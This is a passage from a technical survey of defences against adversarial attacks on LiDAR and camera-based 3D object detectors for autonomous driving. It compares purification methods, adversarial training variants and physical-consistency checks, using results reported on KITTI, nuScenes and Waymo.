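Parsons and Li point out that a driving scene contains around 100,000 points. The spacing between points varies widely with distance. A LiDAR that measures every 0.2 degrees places neighbouring points 3.5 cm apart on a surface 10 metres away and 21 cm apart at 60 metres. At 60 metres, each beam that hits a pedestrian half a metre wide produces two or three points.

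Outlier removal applies one limit on the spacing between points to the whole scan. Nearby surfaces supply most of the points and keep the limit low, so a distant pedestrian's widely spaced points look like noise. If the filter is too strong, it deletes some of those few points, and the detector may miss the person entirely, as it would in a hiding attack, even with no attacker present. Random sampling carries a similar risk, because losing half the points affects the detection of an object with ten points far more than one with a thousand.

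*Diffusion Models-Based Purification for Common Corruptions on Robust 3D Object Detection* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much two preprocessing defences, DUP-Net and IF-Defense, harm detection on whole scenes from KITTI. Without any attack, DUP-Net lowered the average precision of PointPillars from 78.4 to 54.2, and IF-Defense lowered it to 59.4. Both also made the detector worse under every one of 19 natural faults, such as snow and sensor noise. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the loss of distant objects with few points.

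Those scores cover only vehicles. Parsons and Li argue that detection of pedestrians and cyclists would suffer more, because these road users return fewer points than vehicles at any given distance. They did not test this, but the geometry supports their argument.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data, and it can also clean data that somebody has altered. The method first adds random noise to the received point cloud $x_0$. After $t$ steps the result is

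$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. Any shift that the attacker gave a point shrinks by the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, while the random noise around it grows and eventually swamps it.

The second stage removes the noise step by step. At each step, a network estimates the noise in $x_t$ and the method subtracts part of it, until the point cloud is clean. Because the network has learned what undamaged data look like, it tends to restore ordinary surfaces and leave out the attacker's changes. The first stage has to add enough noise to destroy the attack, but too much also destroys small real objects.

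Earlier diffusion purifiers handled single objects. Cai and colleagues adapted the idea to driving scenes with LiDARPure. It divides the scene into cubes with sides of 0.2 metres and treats each one separately, because a whole scene is too large and too sparse. The network also uses a summary of each cube's geometry to guide the denoising, but this summary comes from the damaged scene, so under an attack it would include some of the attacker's changes. LiDARPure adds noise over 1,000 steps and uses a faster solver to remove it in 50.

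On clean KITTI scenes, LiDARPure lowered PointPillars' average precision only from 78.4 to 78.3. It raised average precision from 65.5 to 68.0 across the 19 natural faults, and from 36.5 to 44.6 in snow. Cai and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so the results show only that a purifier can process a whole street scene without losing the cars in it.

LiDARPure took about 1.3 seconds to clean one scene on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The LiDAR used for nuScenes would complete 26 turns in that time. It also cannot restore a region that has lost all its points, which limits its use after a removal attack.

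### Working on the range image

Another way to handle a large, sparse scene is to turn it into an image. A LiDAR measures one distance in each direction, so its points fit naturally into a grid. The distance and direction of a point at $(x, y, z)$ are

$$r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}, \quad \theta = \text{arctan2}(y, x), \quad \phi = \arcsin(z / r).$$

The horizontal angle $\theta$ gives the column, the vertical angle $\phi$ gives the row, and the pixel stores $r$. The result is called a range image.

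The projection also exposes some false points. If a wall stands 8 metres away, the beam that hits it should not also return a point from 20 metres. *LiDAR-SPD* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this projection to remove points that an attacker has inserted behind nearer surfaces. A diffusion model then regenerates points to bring the scene closer to a clean one. On KITTI, the method reduced the success rates of adversarial attacks on 3D detectors by 60%. LiDARPure was not tested directly against attacks in this way.

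The first step should help most against someone who edits the stored point cloud, because editing can leave two points in the same direction, which the projection is meant to detect. A spoofing laser or a real object usually leaves only one point in each direction. If an inserted point lies in front of the real surface, keeping the nearer point would preserve the wrong one.

Diffusion still takes a lot of computation on a range image. In *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) cite LiDAR-SPD when they describe generative purifiers as often far more complex than the networks they protect. Their method, DU-AP, is much smaller. It protects segmentation networks, which label every point as, for example, "road" or "person", and works for those that take range images as input.

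DU-AP treats cleaning as an optimisation problem. Given an attacked range image $Y_n$, it looks for the image $Y$ that solves

$$\min_Y \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|Y_n - Y\|^2 + \lambda R(Y) + \mu \|\nabla_h Y\|^2 .$$

The first term keeps the solution close to what the sensor measured. $R$ is a learned penalty on images that do not look like clean range images, and the last term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ balance the terms.

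An ordinary solver would alternate many times between a small step that lowers the first and last terms and a denoising step that handles $R$. Gkillas and colleagues fix the number of rounds at five, use a small convolutional network for the denoising, and train the whole chain as a single network, a technique called unrolling. Because the formula already specifies part of the computation, DU-AP needs only about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million for the segmentation network that follows it and 5 million for a rival purifier built on a generative network.

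Gkillas and colleagues attacked the range image directly with PGD. This was a harder test than moving points in 3D and then projecting them, because the projection weakens the attack. At the middle of three attack strengths, the segmentation network's IoU changed as follows.

| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, then DU-AP | Attacked, adversarial training instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticPOSS (university campus) | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.460 | 0.431 |
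| SemanticKITTI (streets) | 0.647 | 0.469 | 0.593 | 0.557 |

DU-AP recovered a little under 60% of the lost IoU on SemanticPOSS and about 70% on SemanticKITTI. It worked well for people, raising their IoU on SemanticPOSS from 0.671 to 0.743, compared with 0.765 without an attack. For cars, adversarial training was clearly better, with an IoU of 0.671 compared with 0.547 for DU-AP.

Gkillas and colleagues also ran DU-AP on a demonstration vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer made for vehicles and robots. The data came from a 20-minute drive through a city. Nobody had labelled these scans, so the researchers used the segmentation network's own output on clean data as the correct answer, which gives an unattacked scan an IoU of 1. The weakest attack lowered the IoU to 0.437 and DU-AP raised it to 0.541; the strongest lowered it to 0.325 and DU-AP raised it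 to 0.401. DU-AP recovered less than a fifth of the loss in both cases, a much smaller share than on the public datasets. The network had been trained on data from a 64-beam LiDAR, which probably made it easier to disrupt.

The drive shows that the method can run on a vehicle's computer. Gkillas and colleagues say it runs in real time but give no time per frame, and they do not report how DU-AP affects unattacked scans.

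### Uncovering a hidden vehicle

All the methods so far clean the whole scene. A defence against attacks that hide a vehicle can clean just part of it, because the vehicle's points are usually still in the data and the detector has only failed to recognise them among the points the attacker added. A dense cluster of points on the road with no bounding box is therefore suspicious, and the defence needs to clean only that cluster and run the detector again.

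Two recent methods begin this way but separate the vehicle from the rest differently. Xu and colleagues' method, DPP, applies two fixed rules to a range image of the cluster.

The first rule keeps a point only if its distance from the sensor differs by more than 0.2 metres from that of at least one of its four neighbours in the image. This is nearly the opposite of smoothing, which reduces such jumps in distance. A flat board has almost no jumps, so the rule removes nearly all of it. A vehicle loses most of its flat panels but keeps its outline and corners, which are often enough for a detector to find it.

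The second rule applies to each row of the image. Along a real surface, distance steadily rises, steadily falls or hardly changes, whereas points that a laser injects one by one jump back and forth in distance. DPP keeps a row only if it contains at least ten consecutive points that follow a steady pattern.

Xu and colleagues tested DPP with PointPillars on 400 KITTI scenes after adding points from three hiding attacks. They counted a vehicle as recovered if a predicted box had a bird's-eye-view IoU above 0.1 with the true box, which is a lenient standard.

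| | Boards around the vehicle | Shaped object on the vehicle | Laser points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack points left after the first rule | 4.4% | 21.3% | 22.4% |
| Attack points left after both rules | 4.4% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Vehicles recovered by DPP | 89.7% | 88.3% | 94.6% |
| Vehicles recovered by random sampling | 2.2% | 29.7% | 43.4% |
| Vehicles recovered by an ensemble of four models | 99.7% | 89.7% | 72.1% |

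DPP also discarded 71% of the genuine points in these regions. On clean scenes, more than 95% of vehicles were still detectable after both rules, but a vehicle with few points can lose fewer before it becomes undetectable. In a small road test with boards, DPP recovered the vehicle in 8 of 10 frames. The two failures came at long distance, where the remaining points no longer formed a complete outline. Xu and colleagues tested only vehicles, and a pedestrian at the same range would have even fewer points.

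The filtering took 2.2 milliseconds per frame on a desktop processor. On a Jetson Orin it took 10.2 milliseconds, compared with 168 for the ensemble. These times leave out the search for suspicious clusters. An attacker who knows the two thresholds could shape an object to satisfy them, a problem that Xu and colleagues leave open.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, replace the fixed rules with a learned model of vehicles. Adversarial objects can have any shape, but the vehicles an attacker wants to hide are fairly similar. Their method removes the road surface, picks out the most vehicle-like cluster of points ahead and checks whether the detector has reported it. If not, a network estimates the hidden vehicle's surface, and the method deletes every point too far from it.

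The network estimates 512 surface points for a dense cluster and 128 for a sparse one, because a detailed estimate from few points tends to include surfaces that do not exist. The defence uses these estimated points only to decide which of the real points to pass to the detector.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the defence on KITTI, using four attacks to hide vehicles from an older detector, PIXOR. Two attacks used a specially shaped object on the vehicle's roof, and one used boards hung in the air near it. The fourth was a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the detector's training data so that an ordinary ball on the roof hides the vehicle. The defence recovered 88% to 95% of the hidden vehicles at distances from 10 to 50 metres. An earlier method from the same group, which searches for the points to remove by trial and error, recovered 75% to 88% and took 2 to 3 seconds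 per frame.

The new method took about 0.056 seconds per frame on a workstation, including detection, and 0.09 to 0.12 seconds on a Jetson Orin. On the Orin, it is borderline for a LiDAR that turns ten times a second and too slow for one that turns twenty.

Smoothing the point cloud had been proposed as a defence against the specially shaped objects. It recovered only 12% of the vehicles hidden by boards and 4% of those hidden by the ball, because smoothing can blunt an odd shape but a flat board or a ball is already smooth.

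The defence also worked in real traffic lanes. Using a network trained on KITTI, it recovered a parked saloon car in 87% to 93% of the attacked frames when the adversarial object was cardboard or an exercise ball. It recovered a van in 80%, even after Zhang, Liu and colleagues had added vans to the training data. Each test used only 30 frames, so differences of a few points mean little.

A learned model of vehicles can also add vehicles that aren't there. In simulation, the defence turned a bus shelter into a vehicle in 2.1% of frames and a billboard into one in 1.3%. Such errors could cause needless braking, although a tracker would probably ignore most that last only a single frame.

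Neither method is a general defence. Both react only to clusters that the detector has missed, so a false vehicle that the detector accepts never triggers them. Both also look for cars. Zhang, Liu and colleagues retrained their network on pedestrians and countered 89% of attacks that made a classifier mislabel pedestrians, but that test used single objects.

### What the purifiers have to learn

None of these methods changes the detector's parameters. They differ in what must be trained beforehand and in what they need from the detector.

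| Method | Training data for the purifier | Use of the protected model |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, smoothing, random sampling, outlier removal | None | None |
| DUP-Net, IF-Defense | Undamaged shapes | None |
| LiDARPure | Clean scenes with added noise | None |
| DU-AP | Probably attacked range images | None while driving |
| APC | Clean and attacked versions of the same objects | Features from one classifier during training |
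| DPP | None | Its boxes, then a second run |
| Surface estimation (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | Vehicles with adversarial objects added | Its boxes, then a second run |

A purifier trained on attacked data may fail against an attack it was not trained on. When APC was trained on a single attack on ModelNet40, it reached 86.2% accuracy against that attack and 74.8% on average against the others. Training it on three different kinds of attack, with the same total amount of data, raised its average accuracy over all eleven attacks to 84.7%.

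Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested training without attacks, adding random clusters of points to clean scenes and teaching the network to find the vehicle among them. The network recovered 72% to 90% of the vehicles hidden by boards, compared with 90% to 93% after training on real attacks. The gap was small up to 30 metres and largest beyond 40 metres, where the vehicle itself has few points.

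## Training the model on attacked examples (adversarial training)

Adversarial training changes the detector's parameters by training it to produce the correct boxes on attacked inputs. It requires nothing extra to run in the car and needs no filter to identify false points or pixels. The method often protects a detector against attacks like those in the training data, but protection against other attacks is much less certain. In models that combine camera and LiDAR, it has sometimes made the detector worse.

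### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it small even after an attacker has done the worst that a fixed limit $\epsilon$ allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training frames $x$ with their correct boxes $y$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately. The outer minimum is the training of the model against those attacks. With PGD as the attack, one training step runs as follows.

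1. Take a batch of frames and add a small random change to each, within the limit.
2. Attack the batch with $K$ steps of PGD, leaving the parameters alone. Each step takes one run of the detector and one gradient with respect to the input.
3. Run the detector on the finished attack, compare its output with the original correct boxes, and compute the gradient with respect to the parameters.
4. Update the parameters to lower the loss, and discard the attacked frames.

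A change that caused errors with the model's old parameters may not cause them with the new ones, so the developer has to attack a frame again each time it comes up in training.

### What it costs

Ordinary training makes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to compute gradients for each batch. Adversarial training with $K$-step PGD needs $K$ of these pairs to generate the attack and one more to update the model, or $K+1$ in total. With ten steps, training takes about eleven times as long, so a two-day run takes 22 days. Training on the clean version of each frame as well raises the total to $K+2$.

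Most developers of 3D detectors have looked for a method that needs less computation. Zhang, Hou and Yuan use a single-step attack during training, which only doubles the computation per update but approximates the worst case poorly. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also uses one step, from a random starting point, and trains for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 300 for its ordinary models. A longer schedule took much more time and made the models no more robust.

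Another way to reduce computation is to attack only some of the frames. Li and colleagues, whose patterned objects disturb the detection of vehicles beside them, replaced 10% of the training data of the camera model BEVDet with frames attacked by 20-step PGD, then trained the finished model for two more epochs. If they computed the attacks only once, for a tenth of the 28,130 training frames in nuScenes, the attacks took 56,260 units, the same as the two epochs. But attacks computed in advance become outdated as the model's parameters change.

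Whichever version the developer chooses, the result is a new detector that needs validating again.

### What makes 3D detection harder than classification

A classifier has one loss, for the class, while a detector also has losses for position, size and heading. The attack used in training has to raise some combination of these, and the training doesn't cover attacks on a loss that the combination omits. The combination also affects how much damage an attack does. When Li and colleagues optimised their object only to suppress BEVDet's confidence in the vehicles, mAP fell from 26.3 to 15.1. When they optimised it to displace the boxes as well, mAP fell to 13.1.

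The detection head's architecture may also matter. Chandorkar and colleagues found poor robustness in detectors without anchors, the preset boxes that older networks adjust to fit each object, and concluded that training methods need rethinking.

Most of a point cloud is background, and a distant object contributes very few points. An attack that is allowed to shift every point therefore makes nearly all its changes to road and buildings, and a detector trained on these attacks learns to cope with a disturbed background that few real attackers could produce.

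In LiDAR detectors that sort points into voxels, even the inner maximum is hard to approximate. Many of them describe a voxel by the mean of its $N$ points, so the gradient is the same for each point $p_i$:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i , \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar p}.$$

The attack pushes all the points in a voxel in the same direction, and some of them cross into a neighbouring voxel, where the gradient no longer applies. Zhang, Hou and Yuan saw this effect on SECOND, an older voxel detector, where PGD with a limit of 7 cm *raised* mAP by 3%. They found by trial that reversing every step cut mAP to 71% of its clean value at a limit of 10 cm. Attacks computed on a different detector, PointRCNN, cut it to 50%. A developer who trains SECOND on attacks computed from its own gradients would therefore be training it against the weaker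 attack.

If a car uses both a camera and LiDAR, an attacker can target either sensor or both, so the developer has to decide which of these attacks to include in training.

### Balancing clean and attacked frames

Training on attacked frames usually costs some clean accuracy. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tried to limit the loss with balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which trains on both versions of each frame and gives more weight to whichever the detector currently handles worse. From the clean loss $L_c$ and the attacked loss $L_a$ it computes

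$$p_c = \frac{e^{-L_c}}{e^{-L_c}+e^{-L_a}}, \qquad p_a = 1 - p_c ,$$

and turns each $p$ into a weight $-(1-p)^2 \ln p + 0.5$. It then scales the two weights so that they add up to 1. If the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2, then $p_c$ is 0.73 and $p_a$ is 0.27, and the attacked frame gets 70% of the weight. The constant 0.5 stops either version from losing nearly all of its weight.

The researchers compared BAFT with conventional adversarial training on eight detectors, using KITTI's 3,712 training and 3,769 validation frames. They also attacked detectors on Waymo, but tested the training methods only on KITTI. They trained a separate version of each detector for each of three attacks, which shifted, deleted or added points. In the shifting attack, points could move up to 5 cm in training and 10 cm in testing. The table gives mAP for six of the eight detectors.

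| Detector | Clean: ordinary | Clean: adversarial training | Clean: BAFT | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: adversarial training | Attacked: BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 67.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 4.9 | 47.2 | 44.9 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 10.5 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 13.6 | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| SECOND | 69.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 49.3 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
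| PDV | 75.9 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 87.6 | 76.6 |

The first four rows are good evidence for adversarial training. PointPillars was almost useless under attack, and adversarial training restored about two thirds of its clean score. Conventional adversarial training lowered clean mAP in seven of the eight detectors, by 1.2 to 4.3 points. BAFT lowered it by at most 2.1 points and raised it in three detectors.

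In the last two rows, the detectors did far better on attacked frames than on clean ones, which is a reason to doubt those scores. The most likely explanation is label leaking, an effect known from research on image classifiers. The attack uses the correct boxes to decide where to move each point, so the moved points contain information about where those boxes are. A single-step attack leaves an especially simple pattern, which a network can learn to recognise. If so, PDV's score of 87.6 measures how well it decodes the attack, and a different attack could lower the score again. With BAFT, four of the eight detectors scored higher under attack than without it, and all four were voxel detectors.

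Much of BAFT's advantage on clean frames also comes from including those frames in training. On PDV, adding the two losses with equal weight raised clean mAP from 71.7 to 73.6, and the weighting formula raised it to 74.3.

The gains against point deletion were modest. BAFT raised the eight detectors' average mAP under attack from 45.0 to 51.3, and almost half of that gain came from PDV. It also raised clean mAP for all eight, perhaps because frames with missing points are useful training data for ordinary driving.

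Conventional adversarial training failed worst with added points. It roughly halved the clean mAP of 3DSSD and PointRCNN, which process individual points instead of voxels, to 36.0 and 36.9. It also made both detectors less accurate against added points. BAFT recovered some of the lost accuracy, but PointRCNN still scored 54.5 under attack, compared with 56.8 without any adversarial training.

### Training with two sensors

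Wang, Wu and colleagues asked whether adversarial training helps a detector that uses both a camera and a LiDAR. They built fusion versions of YOLOv4, which draws 2D boxes on the image. One version joined the camera image to a depth map at the input (early fusion). The other joined the two feature maps shortly before the detection head. They call this late fusion, but it is closer to what most papers call intermediate fusion. They trained on a tenth of Waymo's front-camera frames and tested on 202. Training attacks changed pixels by up to 2 brightness levels or shifted LiDAR points by up to 0.3 metres, either everywhere in the frame or only inside the boxes around cars.

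Before any adversarial training, fusion models were more robust to an attack on one sensor than a detector using that sensor alone. Training on image attacks made the early-fusion model less robust to image attacks, except for very strong ones that defeated every model, and reduced its clean mAP from 36.1 to 20.0. The late-fusion model gained some robustness, but only against attacks on the whole image. Training on LiDAR attacks worked better. It clearly improved robustness to attacks on the whole point cloud, with a clean mAP of 30.1. However, when the attack stayed inside the cars' boxes, the model without adversarial training was more robust than any of the adversarially trained models.

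Training on attacked examples from one sensor usually weakened the model against attacks on the other. Training on attacked images did the most harm. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on unreliable images learns to depend on the LiDAR, which makes attacks on the LiDAR more damaging.

Wang, Wu and colleagues describe the failure as overfitting to an unrealistic attacker. After training against changes to every pixel, one model drew a huge box around a car. A planner cannot use such a box to judge whether there is room to pass.

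Training on attacks against both sensors together helped a little. It made the early-fusion model more robust to attacks on the whole image or point cloud than it was without adversarial training. Late fusion still did worse than before against image attacks, and every model did worse against LiDAR attacks inside the bounding boxes around cars. Training on attacks against both sensors, but only inside those boxes, nearly always beat the alternatives, even against attacks on the whole frame.

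Their KITTI experiments measure how much each recipe reduces accuracy on clean data. They include AVOD, a fusion detector that resembles current models more closely because it represents the point cloud as a bird's-eye-view map. The scores are mAP on clean data, and AVOD's cover only cars.

| Attacks in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 45.0 | 74.4 |
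| Whole image | 41.1 | 40.3 | 68.5 |
| Image, cars only | 44.1 | 42.2 | 70.9 |
| Whole point cloud | 39.8 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| Point cloud, cars only | 41.2 | 41.7 | 69.9 |
| Both sensors, whole | 42.4 | 40.5 | 67.2 |
| Both sensors, cars only | 44.6 | 42.8 | 71.3 |

Restricting the attack to cars had smaller drawbacks in every case. Adversarial training also helped AVOD more than the YOLO models. Training AVOD on attacks against one sensor made it slightly more robust on that sensor and less robust on the other, while training on attacks against both made it much more robust to image attacks.

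Training on attacked images clearly improved the Waymo models' resistance to black-box image attacks, which were computed on a camera-only model and then applied to the fusion model. Training on attacked LiDAR data did not improve this resistance.

These models date from 2020, most of them detect in 2D, and all the YOLO models were trained on single-step attacks. A stronger training attack might have given better results. The experiments are still a good reason to test a fusion model against attacks on each sensor after any adversarial training, including the sensor that was not attacked during training.

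### Curricula and teachers

More recent work changes how the detector meets the difficult examples. Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *INTACT*, use a curriculum, which starts with easy disturbances and makes them harder. They first train a teacher network on many small classification tasks with different kinds of noise, so that it adapts quickly to new ones. The teacher's gradients show which points matter most to its decisions. A second network, the student, then trains on point clouds with those points deleted or shifted. At first up to 90% of the points receive mild noise. As training goes on, the share falls towards 50% and the noise grows stronger. An extra loss term,

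$$\|\nabla_x f_S(x) - \nabla_x f_T(x)\|^2 ,$$

penalises the student $f_S$ for being sensitive to different points than the teacher $f_T$. Only the student runs in the car.

The table shows KITTI results under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, for an old detector and a more recent one.

| Detector and class | No noise, ordinary training | Noise, ordinary training | Noise, curriculum only | Noise, full INTACT |
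|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, cars | 77.3 | 50.9 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| PointPillars, pedestrians | 52.3 | 35.4 | 47.1 | 50.7 |
| CenterFormer, cars | 75.0 | 55.8 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| CenterFormer, pedestrians | 78.0 | 39.2 | 49.8 | 52.9 |

INTACT restored nearly all the accuracy lost on cars, but CenterFormer recovered only about a third of the accuracy it lost on pedestrians. When the researchers deleted half the points instead, accuracy recovered well in both classes, with CenterFormer reaching 76.9 for pedestrians.

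*INTACT* tests only random noise and random deletion, despite the word "adversarial" in its full title, and it does not report the trained detectors' clean accuracy. Resistance to random damage is weak evidence of resistance to an optimised attack. Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained their eight detectors with a data augmentation method that randomly deletes, mixes and jitters points. Under PGD, the detectors kept on average 47.9% of their clean mAP, compared with 47.3% without the augmentation. INTACT aims its disturbances at important points, so it may work better than this augmentation, but these tests do not show whether it does.

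Distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs or features, can also improve robustness. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents its method, MRPD, as an alternative to computationally demanding training on adversarial examples. The student is a point cloud classifier with a frozen backbone, and training adjusts only its prompts, small sets of numbers that accompany the input.

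Three teacher networks guide the student network during training. The first is an image network that processes depth images of the object. Changes that fool a 3D network often weaken when the points are converted to an image, so this teacher's features stay fairly stable under attack. The second is a text network that provides a description of each class, and the third is a stronger 3D network that receives the clean shape. For each object, the student imitates only the teachers that have the correct class among their top predictions. The developer discards the teachers after training, so the method adds no computation when the student is deployed.

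Gu and colleagues tested MRPD and adversarial training against eight attacks with full access to the model. On the synthetic shapes of ModelNet40, MRPD averaged 72.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 65.9% for adversarial training, and both had clean accuracy of about 90%. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, MRPD averaged 67.4% under attack and adversarial training 64.2%. However, adversarial training had higher clean accuracy on these scans (83.5% compared with 78.8%) and did better against PGD and point deletion.

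The accuracy of both methods varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On ModelNet40, the adversarially trained model's accuracy ranged from 88.0% under PGD to 32.6% under AdvPC, an attack designed to transfer between networks. MRPD's ranged from 89.1% to 40.0%. ModelNet40 contains single objects, and MRPD relies on an image of one whole object, so extending it to a street with dozens of partly hidden road users would require changes to the method as well as the dataset.

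### Attacks missing from the training data

Li and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether robustness carries over. Their BEVDet model trained with 10% PGD frames had seen faint noise of up to 8 brightness levels, but no adversarial objects. They tested it with the object they had optimised against the original model, placed beside vehicles, and used the same grey cylinder as the control.

| | Original BEVDet | After training on PGD |
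|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| mAP with grey cylinder | 27.5 | 25.1 |
| mAP with adversarial object | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| Attack success rate | 45% | 35% |

The training did carry over a little. The pattern on the object lowered the original model's score by 11.6 points beyond the effect of the cylinder, and the trained model's by 7.5. But the trained model had started from a lower score, so it ended up only 1.7 points better under attack, while its clean mAP fell by 2.5 points. Li and colleagues also reused the object instead of optimising a new one against the trained model, and an attacker who did optimise one would probably do more damage. On the other hand, the training lasted only two epochs, with a tenth of the frames attacked, so the result is weak evidence of what full adversarial training could achieve.

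Training on the relevant class of attack helps more, but the benefit is limited. For instance, training on posters worked well against a single fixed poster but less well against AdvRoad's varied ones. Zhang, Hou and Yuan attribute the success of adversarial objects on car roofs to a lack of such scenes in the training data, and expect data augmentation to make these attacks less successful.

Lu and Radha (2023), in *ScAR*, show that protection can end abruptly even within one class of attack. They noticed that the vehicles in driving datasets are nearly all of similar size, so they attacked detectors by enlarging or shrinking objects in the point cloud. The attack requires no knowledge of the model. Their defence rescales the training objects so that all sizes within a chosen range are equally common. Because this needs no gradients, they could generate the examples in advance. For KITTI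 they generated 18,560, five times the size of the original training set.

Enlarging every object by 20% reduced SECOND's average precision from 75.0 to 19.4. After SECOND was trained on sizes up to 40% above and below the mean, its average precision was 75.6 under this attack and 75.5 on clean data, so the training did not reduce its precision on clean data. The next table shows SECOND's recall on KITTI, the percentage of objects it found, for two training ranges.

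| Change in object size | Ordinary training | Trained on ±20% | Trained on ±40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% smaller | 0.0 | 0.1 | 49.1 |
| 20% smaller | 17.5 | 60.4 | 65.0 |
| 20% larger | 48.6 | 70.3 | 74.1 |
| 40% larger | 7.4 | 21.8 | 66.2 |

The detector trained on size changes of ±20% did almost as badly as the ordinary one on objects 40% smaller. But part of the apparent damage comes from the scoring rule. If a car is 20% larger in every dimension and the detector centres a box of the usual size exactly on it, the IoU is $1/1.2^3 = 0.58$. This counts as a miss because it is below KITTI's threshold of 0.7, although a self-driving car would still brake for the box.

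*DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for an attack that hides parts of the surroundings from the software a car uses to work out its position. Adding 1,000 attacked samples to the training data brought performance close to its level before the attack. The test used the same attack as the training, so the result supports adversarial training only for localisation and only against a known attack.

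Detectors trained with BAFT were also more robust to natural faults. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested them on missing laser beams, snow, lost object points, jitter and interference from other LiDARs, and they consistently outperformed ordinary detectors. For instance, training SECOND on deleted points raised its mAP by 3.1 points when beams were missing and by 0.9 in snow. These gains may be reason enough for a developer to use the method, even if attacks are not a concern.

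Robustness is harder to transfer between attacks that hide objects and attacks that invent them, because the two require opposite behaviour from the detector. A detector trained on objects with most of their points deleted learns to report a car from very little evidence. The PointPillars version trained on nuScenes already did this, which made it hard to hide objects from but easy to fool with spoofed vehicles. Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested each trained detector only on the kind of attack in its training data, so their results cannot show whether training against deleted points makes a detector easier to fool with added ones.

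## Recognising that an attack is under way (adversarial detection)

Adversarial detection leaves the 3D detector unchanged and tests whether its boxes, or the points that produced them, are physically possible. A spoofing laser can make a LiDAR record a false distance, but it cannot easily reproduce the other effects a solid car has on a scan, such as hiding the road behind it.

Most published checks look for false objects, and most of their tests use the same attacker model, in which the attacker can inject up to 200 points and places the object 5 to 8 metres ahead. These limits reflected the state of the art in 2020. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 points into the older LiDAR that the model was based on, so the model now looks too weak for that sensor. They could not draw a chosen shape on newer LiDARs with timing randomisation, so it is probably too strong for those.

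### Beams that pass through a car

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, first worked out why so few points can fool a detector. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, but detectors also learn to report cars that are far away or mostly hidden, which return far fewer. They moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones, one set at a time, to just in front of the LiDAR. Three detectors still reported every car, with almost unchanged confidence, even though a real car that close could return so few points only if something stood in front of it, and these scenes had no such obstruction.

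Their check, CARLO, takes one scan and the detector's boxes and measures how much of the laser light went through each box. It uses two ratios:

$$f = \frac{\text{free cells in the box}}{\text{all cells in the box}}, \qquad g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{points in front of, inside and behind the box}} .$$

For $f$, CARLO divides the box into cells 25 cm wide and counts a cell as free if a beam crossed it on the way to something farther away. For $g$, it counts only points in the directions that the box covers. Suppose 1,000 beams are aimed at the box. If a real car stops 950 of them, $g$ is 0.05. If a false car made of 60 points is there instead, the other 940 beams pass through, so $g$ is 0.94.

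The first ratio, $f$, separates real cars from false ones cleanly, but it takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle. The second, $g$, takes 5 milliseconds, but when the box is slightly out of place, points on the road surface make real and false cars harder to tell apart. CARLO therefore computes $g$ for every box, uses two thresholds to classify the clear cases, and computes $f$ only for the rest. It then deletes the boxes classified as false.

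CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. Sun and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack meant to shrink the false car's box so that it contains less free space. It failed, but it could only move or turn the injected points as a group. That hardly changes the size of the box, so a more flexible attacker might do better.

The same paper proposes SVF (sequential view fusion), which changes the model instead of checking its output. SVF arranges the points as the LiDAR's front view, where a partly hidden car appears right beside whatever is hiding it. A segmentation network gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle, and the detector receives these probabilities along with the points. SVF cut the attack's average success rate to 2.3%, lower than with CARLO. But the developer must retrain the detector, and PointPillars' average precision for moderately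 difficult cars in KITTI fell from 76.9 to 74.1. Adding false cars to the training data without using the front view only lowered the success rate against PointPillars from 83.6% to 70.1%.

### Empty ground behind an object

In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) use the gap that a solid object leaves in the point cloud behind it, which they call a 3D shadow. They found 3D shadows behind 597 of 607 labelled objects in KITTI.

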